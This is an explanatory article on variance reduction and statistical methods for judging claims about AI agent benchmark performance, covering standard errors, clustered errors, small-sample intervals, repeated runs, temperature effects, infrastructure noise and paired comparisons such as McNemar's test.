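# Variance Reduction for Claims about Frontier AI Agent Performance

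## What makes a performance claim credible

An AI agent is a language model working inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, such as fixing bugs in real programs, each with a scoring rule. A run is one complete attempt at one task. Runs take time and money, and an agent that solves a task on one run may fail on the next, so a benchmark score is an estimate from a limited and noisy sample. Variance reduction is the branch of statistics that studies how to get a more precise estimate from the same number of observations. Its methods come largely from survey sampling and computer simulation, and many of them also apply to agents.

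Suppose that agent A solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark and agent B solves 66%. To claim credibly that A is better, a tester must first define "better" by choosing an estimand, the quantity the tester wants to know. The obvious choice here is pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in a single run, averaged over a defined population of tasks. The 70% is an estimate of A's pass@1. The gap between A and B must also be larger than luck would readily produce, and the test must be free of bias, meaning systematic error that would remain in the average of many repeated experiments.

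Luck has a standard measure. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and for a success rate p on n independent pass/fail tasks it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). If the benchmark has 100 tasks and each agent ran once on each, the standard errors are 4.6 points for A and 4.7 for B. For the difference between two independent estimates the squares add, which gives 6.6 points. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a recipe that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments when the sample is large. For A's lead it runs from −9 to +17 points. Zero lies well inside, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level, the level at which a tester would wrongly announce a difference in one experiment out of twenty if the agents were equal. With 500 tasks the interval is still −2 to +10. (A task-by-task comparison of the two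 agents would usually narrow it.)

### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

Part of the luck lies in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and part in how the agent happens to perform on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separated the two by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. Write the score on task i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

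where x_i is the agent's average score on that task over endlessly many runs, and ε_i is the deviation of the one run that the tester observed. The deviation averages zero on every task, so it cannot correlate with x_i. The variance of a score (its average squared distance from the mean) is therefore the sum of Var(x), the spread of true success rates from task to task, and E[σ²], the run-to-run variance averaged over tasks. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides both by n:

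Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

For pass/fail scores, the run-to-run and task-to-task terms always add up to p(1 − p). An agent that scores 70% has a total of 0.21 whether it always solves the same seven tasks in ten and never the other three, or has a 70% chance of solving each task. Running each task K times divides the run-to-run term by K but does not change the task-to-task term. Repeats therefore don't reduce the variance for the first agent, while for the second a repeat reduces it as much as a new task would.

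Coding agents tend to solve a given task on nearly every run or on almost none. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold and found an intraclass correlation, the share of single-run variance that lies between tasks, of 0.71 to 0.82. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that ran eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, and run-to-run variation made up only 34% of the variance that the pass/fail formula gives. At an intraclass correlation of 0.75, even unlimited reruns of the same tasks would cut the variance by only a quarter and the standard error by 13%. Run-to-run variation still matters when score gaps are small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores from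 ten repeats of an unchanged agent on a 500-task benchmark could span 2.2 to 6.0 points.

All this assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a population of interest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the conditions, which include that the test data are independent of the models and drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Benchmarks are seldom built this way. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from twelve Python code repositories, with nearly half from the web framework Django and over 80% from five repositories. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and the selection favoured fixes that came with tests and a clear description.

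The tasks in this benchmark are hard to describe as a random sample of any particular body of software work, so an error bar on the score applies, at best, to other tasks collected the same way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that more items can improve precision within the tested operation without providing any reason to extend the result to professional work.

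A tester can also limit a claim to the tasks tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it omits task-to-task variance, since the tasks would be the same in any repetition. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that A is better than B at this kind of work needs a wider error bar than a claim that A beats B on these 100 tasks.

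### What precision costs

The standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size. At a 70% success rate, 100 tasks give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 tasks, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100. A method with lower variance needs a smaller sample for the same standard error. The sample shrinks by a factor equal to the variance ratio, which is the variance of the plain estimate divided by the variance of the improved one. A method that cuts the standard deviation to a third has a variance ratio of nine, so 100 runs with it are as precise as 900 without it.

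The square-root rule counts independent tasks, however, and tasks often come in clusters. Questions about one passage of text, or bugs from one repository, tend to succeed or fail together. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds to the ordinary squared standard error a term for tasks in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks that share a cluster. If tasks in a cluster tend to score on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If their results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

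On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller obtained a naive standard error of 0.44 points and a clustered one of 1.34, about three times as large. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the 9,622 questions provided roughly as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio between the two standard errors varies too much across tests to guess without computing it. It was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

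Repeated runs of one task form a cluster too. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each has 1,000 results, and at a 70% success rate the formula for independent results gives a standard error of 1.4 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.75, the correct standard error for the wider population of tasks is 4.0 points, and the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 129 independent ones. The evaluator should average the runs within each task and compute the standard error across the 100 task averages.

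### Small samples and zero successes

The formula of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. This approximation can be poor when there are few tasks. If an agent solves 19 tasks out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it solves all 20, the interval has zero width, even though 20 tasks are too few to determine the agent's success rate exactly.

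Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed data many times, did not fix this.

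Better intervals are easy to compute:

- The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses the standard error that each candidate success rate would imply. For 19 out of 20 it runs from 76% to 99%.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least the stated coverage, and is usually wider than necessary.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the success rate. With a uniform prior, S successes and F failures give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits.

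Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports the best scores on simulated pass/fail data for Wilson and for the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with the prior Beta(½, ½). Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a small error compared with the threefold error from ignoring clusters. But small samples and clustering can occur together, as in a benchmark with only twelve repositories and therefore few clusters. In the same simulations, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout.

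Zero successes need particular care, because safety arguments may rest on them. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is u, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − u)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 10 of its attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. An agent that succeeds one time in four would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests. After 300 failures in 300 attempts the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. For larger n, the limit after n straight failures is approximately 3/n.

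The runs must again be independent draws from whatever the claim is about. If an agent fails all 30 runs at each of ten tasks, those 300 failures put an upper bound of about 1% on its average success rate on those ten tasks. The bound for the whole population of similar tasks is much looser, at about 26%, because an agent that could solve a quarter of the population every time would still have about a one in eighteen chance of meeting none of those tasks in a random sample of ten.

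### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. A common target is 80% power at the 5% significance level. For this target, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) approximates the number of observations needed on each side of a comparison as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation of one observation and gap is the difference to be detected. At a pass rate near 68%, a pass/fail result has a variance of about 0.217, so detecting a gap of 0.04 between separate samples takes about 2,170 tasks per agent. With 100 tasks per agent, the power to detect that gap is about 9%.

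A weak test misses real differences and tends to exaggerate the ones it detects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this happens because unusually large estimates are the most likely to cross the significance threshold. With 100 tasks per agent, a gap must reach about 13 points to be significant. If agent A's true lead over agent B is 4 points, every significant result in A's favour overstates that lead at least threefold, and roughly one significant result in twenty favours B.

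Miller's version of the calculation treats tasks and repeats separately. The number of independent tasks for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' true success rates, σ²_A and σ²_B are their average run-to-run variances, K_A and K_B are the runs per task, and δ is the gap to detect. With ω² = 1/9 and no run-to-run noise, a 3-point gap needs 969 questions. (Miller derives the 1/9 from uniformly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. That correlation in fact gives 1/12, and 727 questions.)

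When the number of tasks is fixed, the formula can be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the test would detect with the chosen power. In Miller's example of 198 questions with ω² = 1/9 and run-to-run variances of 1/6, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. An evaluator can calculate this before the full evaluation, using variances estimated from a pilot.

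### Noise and bias

Larger samples and better estimators reduce noise but not bias, so if the scoring is wrong, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Sixty-four runs give a fairly precise estimate of the success rate on one task, but that precision is of little use if the tests reject correct programs. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which inflates scores.

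OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score OpenAI cites there is 80.3%, with a naive standard error of only about 1.5 points.

Comparing two agents removes some bias. A test that no correct solution can pass lowers the scores of both A and B, and mostly shrinks the gap between them. Errors that affect one agent more than the other do not cancel. For example, one agent may have had more exposure to the answers, or the tester may have failed to draw out one agent's full ability, which is called weak elicitation. If A's developer trained on the benchmark's solutions and B's did not, A's 4-point lead could persist over any number of runs and still disappear on new code.

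## How noisy agent benchmarks are, and what repeated runs fix

Running the same agent on the same tasks several times shows how much its results vary from run to run, and averaging the runs reduces that noise. Averaging improves the final estimate less when more of the variance lies between tasks, or when all the runs share a condition whose effect averaging cannot remove.

### Where the noise comes from

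A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

Hardware adds noise even at temperature 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes in one batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

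Agents also depend on things outside the model, such as web pages, downloads and other programs, which may respond differently each time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines web-browsing agents and warns that a single-run success rate reflects both the agent's ability and the state of the websites during that run. With the same number of interaction steps, a plain agent could beat one with added memory or skills in one run and lose to it in another. Limits on time and memory can also end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

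The grader can be noisy too, especially if it is a language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, had its judge grade the same recorded runs three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Repeating both the runs and the grading three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The judge was clearly a substantial source of noise, although three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and GPT-5.4 ran with different settings in the two tests.

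Judges contributed less of the variance in *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluated one coding agent five times. Formal checks of whether the agent had reached the required final state accounted for 60.5% of the variance in its overall score. Of the 32 test points, 16 passed these checks in some runs and failed them in others.

### How a small difference grows

An agent works in a loop. The model writes text and calls a tool, the scaffold adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before its next step. A token that differs between two runs therefore changes the input to every later step.

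Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one task from Django, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The other searched a whole directory, retrieved more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

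An early mistake can also invalidate later work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as an individual instead of a company. It lost 1 of the task's 33 points for that mistake, then another 9 because four later checks looked for invoices, a payment and a balance under the company's name.

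Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because differences between runs have more time to grow, but pass/fail scores on long tasks can vary little if agents almost always fail. The run-to-run variance on a task with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero if the agent always fails. No model in *SaaS-Bench* fully completed even 4% of the tasks, so pass/fail scores had little room to vary. The partial scores varied much more, enough that keeping the best of three attempts raised them by roughly 8 points across four models.

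### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points quoted earlier comes from an experiment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds (nano-agent and R2E-Gym) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

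The standard deviation of the benchmark score across repeats was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. This is a better guide to a single comparison than the range, which widens as a tester adds repeats. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single evaluations of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. A tester would need about 9 evaluations of each agent to detect a true 2-point improvement with 80% power, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers account only for random variation between runs, so they apply to claims about those 500 tasks.

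The agents in this experiment solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and stronger models' results may vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several newer models. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the standard deviation was about 0.025, far larger than the 0.001 difference between their grades.

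Noise also depends on the number of tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of one trained model on several benchmarks. The scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most of them, and by about 11 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks.

### Success at least once, and success every time

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure how consistent an agent is. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If a tester has run each of N tasks m times, and c_i of the runs on task i succeeded, the estimates are

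pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, only 6 contain no success, so the task contributes 98% to pass@5. It contributes nothing to pass^5, since no set of five contains only successes.

For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. An agent that always solved the same tasks would have scored 34.4% on all three. If every task had instead had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual results fall between these extremes. The agent solved some tasks reliably, hardly ever solved others, and solved many only some of the time. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent,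 with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Pass@5 and pass^5 are different estimands, and a fair comparison uses the same one for both agents. Pass@5 suits a user who can try five times and recognise a correct result, while pass^5 is more relevant to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

### How much repetition helps

Because repeats reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, their benefit has a limit. Miller calculates it for a case in which the success rates x on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then

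Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

and the average run-to-run variance is

E[x(1 − x)] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

A single run per task has a total variance of 1/4 per task. With K runs it is 1/12 + 1/(6K), so the share of the single-run variance that remains is

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two runs per task remove a third of the variance and four remove half. Even unlimited runs remove only two thirds.

For any intraclass correlation ρ, the remaining share is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. Evenly spread difficulty corresponds to ρ = 1/3.

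| Share of variance between tasks (ρ) | 2 runs per task | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 63% | 55% | 50% |
| 3/4 | 88% | 81% | 78% | 75% |

*Variance that remains, as a percentage of the variance with one run per task.*

The KTH results give a rough idea of which row applies. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which implies an average run-to-run variance per task of 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. That is about half of its total variance of 0.226, so it belongs in the middle row. Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies that run-to-run variance is about a quarter of the total. It belongs in the last row, close to the coding agents that Srinivasan and colleagues measured.

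Repeated runs help more when the claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark, because averaging K runs then divides all the relevant variance by K. They also help more in a paired comparison, because much of the variance between tasks cancels in the difference.

If a claim is about a single task, repeated runs are the only way to make it more precise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. Six pairings of agent and model ran 52 times each, scored by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing favoured the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each. Making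 three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules still raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt.

### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 looks like a cheap way to remove run-to-run noise. In the KTH experiment it failed to do so. The standard deviation between repeats did not fall for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and it rose for four. (With ten repeats at each setting, none of these increases is conclusive on its own.)

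Lowering the temperature can also change how many tasks an agent solves. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 on the same scaffold scored almost the same at both, with 63.5% and 63.8%. Testing an agent at a temperature other than its normal one can therefore give a heavily biased estimate of its normal performance.

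Miller shows that lowering the temperature may not reduce the total variance, even if the average score stays the same and the run-to-run noise disappears. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question above 0.5 right and every one below 0.5 wrong. The run-to-run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

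### Limits that affect every run

Some differences between evaluations persist no matter how many times a tester repeats them. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports running the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task. The loosest level had no cap. From the strictest level to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

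Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but did not clearly change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The benchmark had become easier because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points in a test of 227 problems with ten runs each.

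A resource limit applies to every run, so averaging over repeats does not remove its effect. If two laboratories use different limits, their scores estimate different quantities. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it did not measure this effect. Traffic would affect runs from one evening in similar ways, so spreading runs over several days would help to average out the variation.

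Benchmark maintainers can reduce these problems. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory limits that rarely affect the result. They set an eight-hour limit for every task and repaired 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable graders.

### More tasks or more runs per task

Suppose that a tester can afford R runs in total and has an unlimited supply of equally expensive tasks. With K runs on each of R/K tasks, the variance of the average score is

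(K × Var(x) + E[σ²]) / R

where E[σ²] is the average run-to-run variance. This grows with K whenever tasks differ in difficulty, so the best choice is one run on each of R tasks. For example, an agent with a 70% success rate and ρ = 0.75 would have a standard error of 2.0 points after one run on each of 500 tasks, and 4.1 points after five runs on each of 100 tasks.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, derived the same result for variants of a task. Running each variant once gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate over variants, with the lowest variance for a given number of runs. They tested whether bugs became harder for agents to fix when the software repositories were rewritten without changing the programs' behaviour. For each of 54 tasks, an agent ran 20 times on the original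 code and once on each of 20 variants. Twenty runs per condition were still too few for individual tasks, where a change had to reach about 25 percentage points to be significant. Averaged over a benchmark's tasks, success rates fell by up to 6.7 points, and the fall was significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

New tasks are seldom free, however. Someone has to write and check each one, and a benchmark may have no more to offer. If preparing a task costs as much as c runs, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs per task as

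K = √(c × E[σ²] / Var(x))

With ρ = 0.75, a task that costs as much to prepare as 12 runs is worth running twice, and one that costs as much as 48 runs is worth running four times. If difficulty were evenly spread, the first task would be worth running about five times.

A few repeats can also show how precise an estimate is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered how to estimate the average result of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, or 4,400 results in total. If the five results on each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average. But the tester can't tell from single runs whether they agree, so an interval with guaranteed coverage must stay wide. They proposed running every task once, repeating a random 220, and using the number of disagreements to bound the error. On recorded LiveCodeBench results, this gave narrower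 intervals than spreading the same 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The advantage applies to claims about a fixed set of tasks. For claims about a wider population of tasks, the ordinary standard error across tasks already includes the variance between tasks and between runs, even with one run per task.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how close the agents' scores are. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed existing results on subsets of tasks to see when a subset would support the same decisions as the full benchmark. Deciding which of two agents was ahead took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons unresolved, but 55% was enough when the decision used a 5-point threshold.

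### When more tasks do not help

More tasks average out the luck of the task sample, but they cannot show how a model would perform in a different scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to find out which rankings would hold up under new conditions. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a ranking of models on one benchmark it is

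reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/n + V_model×scaffold/a + V_rest/(n × a))

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of scaffolds, and each V is a variance. V_model×scaffold measures how much some models gain from particular scaffolds. Raising n does nothing to reduce that term.

On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, rankings of complete systems (each a model in a particular scaffold) had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

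This follows the same principle as preferring new tasks over repeats, which is to add more of whatever causes most of the variance in the claim. A company choosing a complete system can keep the scaffold fixed and add tasks, while a claim about the model itself requires tests in several scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks when ranking models across many kinds of work. They project that the reliability of the rankings would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for the same number of tasks. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, 83% less than the full set costs.

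These projections are based on only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, across nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The evidence that scaffolds can change a ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact number of tasks or scaffolds in the projections.

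## Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a sample with unusually many hard tasks lowers both scores but has much less effect on the gap between them. A paired design takes advantage of this by analysing the difference in scores on each task. The estimated gap is the same as when the two sets of scores are analysed separately, but its standard error is usually smaller.

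### The paired standard error

Let s_A and s_B be the two agents' scores on a randomly drawn task, and let d_A and d_B be the deviations of those scores from each agent's own mean. The squared deviation of the difference is

(d_A − d_B)² = d_A² + d_B² − 2 d_A d_B

Averaging over tasks turns the first two terms into variances and the product d_A d_B into the covariance:

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

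Dividing this variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the paired standard error. The covariance is positive if the agents tend to beat their own averages on the same tasks. If each agent had a separate sample of tasks, the covariance would be zero and the formula would reduce to the one for two independent estimates.

Miller shows that the covariance depends only on how closely the agents' true success rates rise and fall together across tasks, because the luck of A's run on a task is normally unrelated to the luck of B's. The covariance is therefore larger when the same tasks are hard for both agents.

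Run-to-run noise limits how much pairing can reduce variance. If both agents have the same variance and their scores have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. Even two identical copies of an agent have a correlation no higher than the intraclass correlation. Pairing therefore removes at most three quarters of the variance when the intraclass correlation is 0.75, and at most a third when it is 1/3.

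### A worked example

Suppose that agents A and B each run once on the same 500 tasks, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

A scores 70% and B scores 66%, a gap of 4 points. An unpaired analysis adds the two variances:

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.434

The standard error is √(0.434/500), or 2.9 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z value of 1.4, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

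The covariance is the share of tasks that both agents solved minus the product of their success rates:

0.60 − 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.138

Subtracting twice this amount leaves a variance of 0.158 and a standard error of 1.8 points, so z rises to 2.2. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead shrinks from between −2 and +10 points to between +0.5 and +7.5.

The variance is 2.7 times as large without pairing, so a tester would need about 1,370 tasks per agent to match the precision of 500 paired tasks. If A's true lead is 4 points, pairing raises the chance of detecting it with 500 tasks from about 27% to 61%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 780 paired tasks.

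### McNemar's test

The agents had the same result on 420 of the 500 tasks. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the other 80, which statisticians call discordant. If the agents were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With b tasks that only A solved and c that only B solved, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √80 = 2.24

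This is almost the same as the paired z value. They differ slightly because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if the true gap were zero.

When there are few discordant tasks, a tester can replace the normal approximation with exact coin-toss probabilities. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version was too conservative, which reduced its power. Even with 100 pairs, its false positive rate was barely above 3% instead of the intended 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In the worked example, the exact p-value is 0.033 and the mid-p value is 0.026.

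McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail for each task. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 research questions, took the majority result of three runs per question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.243). Taking a majority vote changes the estimand. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has a 10% chance of doing so in at least two of three runs. To compare pass@1, the tester should average each agent's runs on each task and apply the paired standard error to the differences between the agents' averages.

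### What pairing saves in practice

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models, including agents on SWE-bench Verified. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. The unpaired error is about 1.4 times as large, so pairing typically halves the variance. This rule of thumb would give an error of about 2.1 points in the worked example, where the agents agree somewhat more than usual.

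Combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs reduces variance more than either does alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must typically differ by at least 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired analysis of single runs. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4.

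*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports full results for eleven combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort on the same 110 game-programming tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 51 tasks and GPT-5.5, at its "high" setting, solved 38. Claude solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude did not. From these counts, the standard error of the gap in solve rates is 6.6 percentage points without pairing and 4.8 with it, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 1.9.

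The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.024 for this pair. But the pair was one of 55 compared, and La and colleagues treat the result as a tie after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test also assumes that tasks are independent, yet 34 of the 110 came from a single game project. When tasks are clustered, the tester should compute the clustered standard error of the task-by-task differences.

### Sharing more than the tasks

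Agents can share other kinds of luck too. Under common random numbers, a method from computer simulation, the alternatives run with the same random events, so that luck that affects them equally cancels in the difference. An evaluator who controls the test environment can share:

- the task instance, including the files, accounts and data that the agent finds at the start;
- the environment seed, a number from which a program generates all its "random" events;
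- a simulated user's goals, personality and knowledge, although the user's replies will still depend on what the agent says;
- the tools' responses, including any delays and failures.

In *ComplexMCP* (2026), one seed determines which users exist in a simulated office and what permissions they have. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. In games, players can swap sides and replay with the same random events, which is called duplicate dealing.

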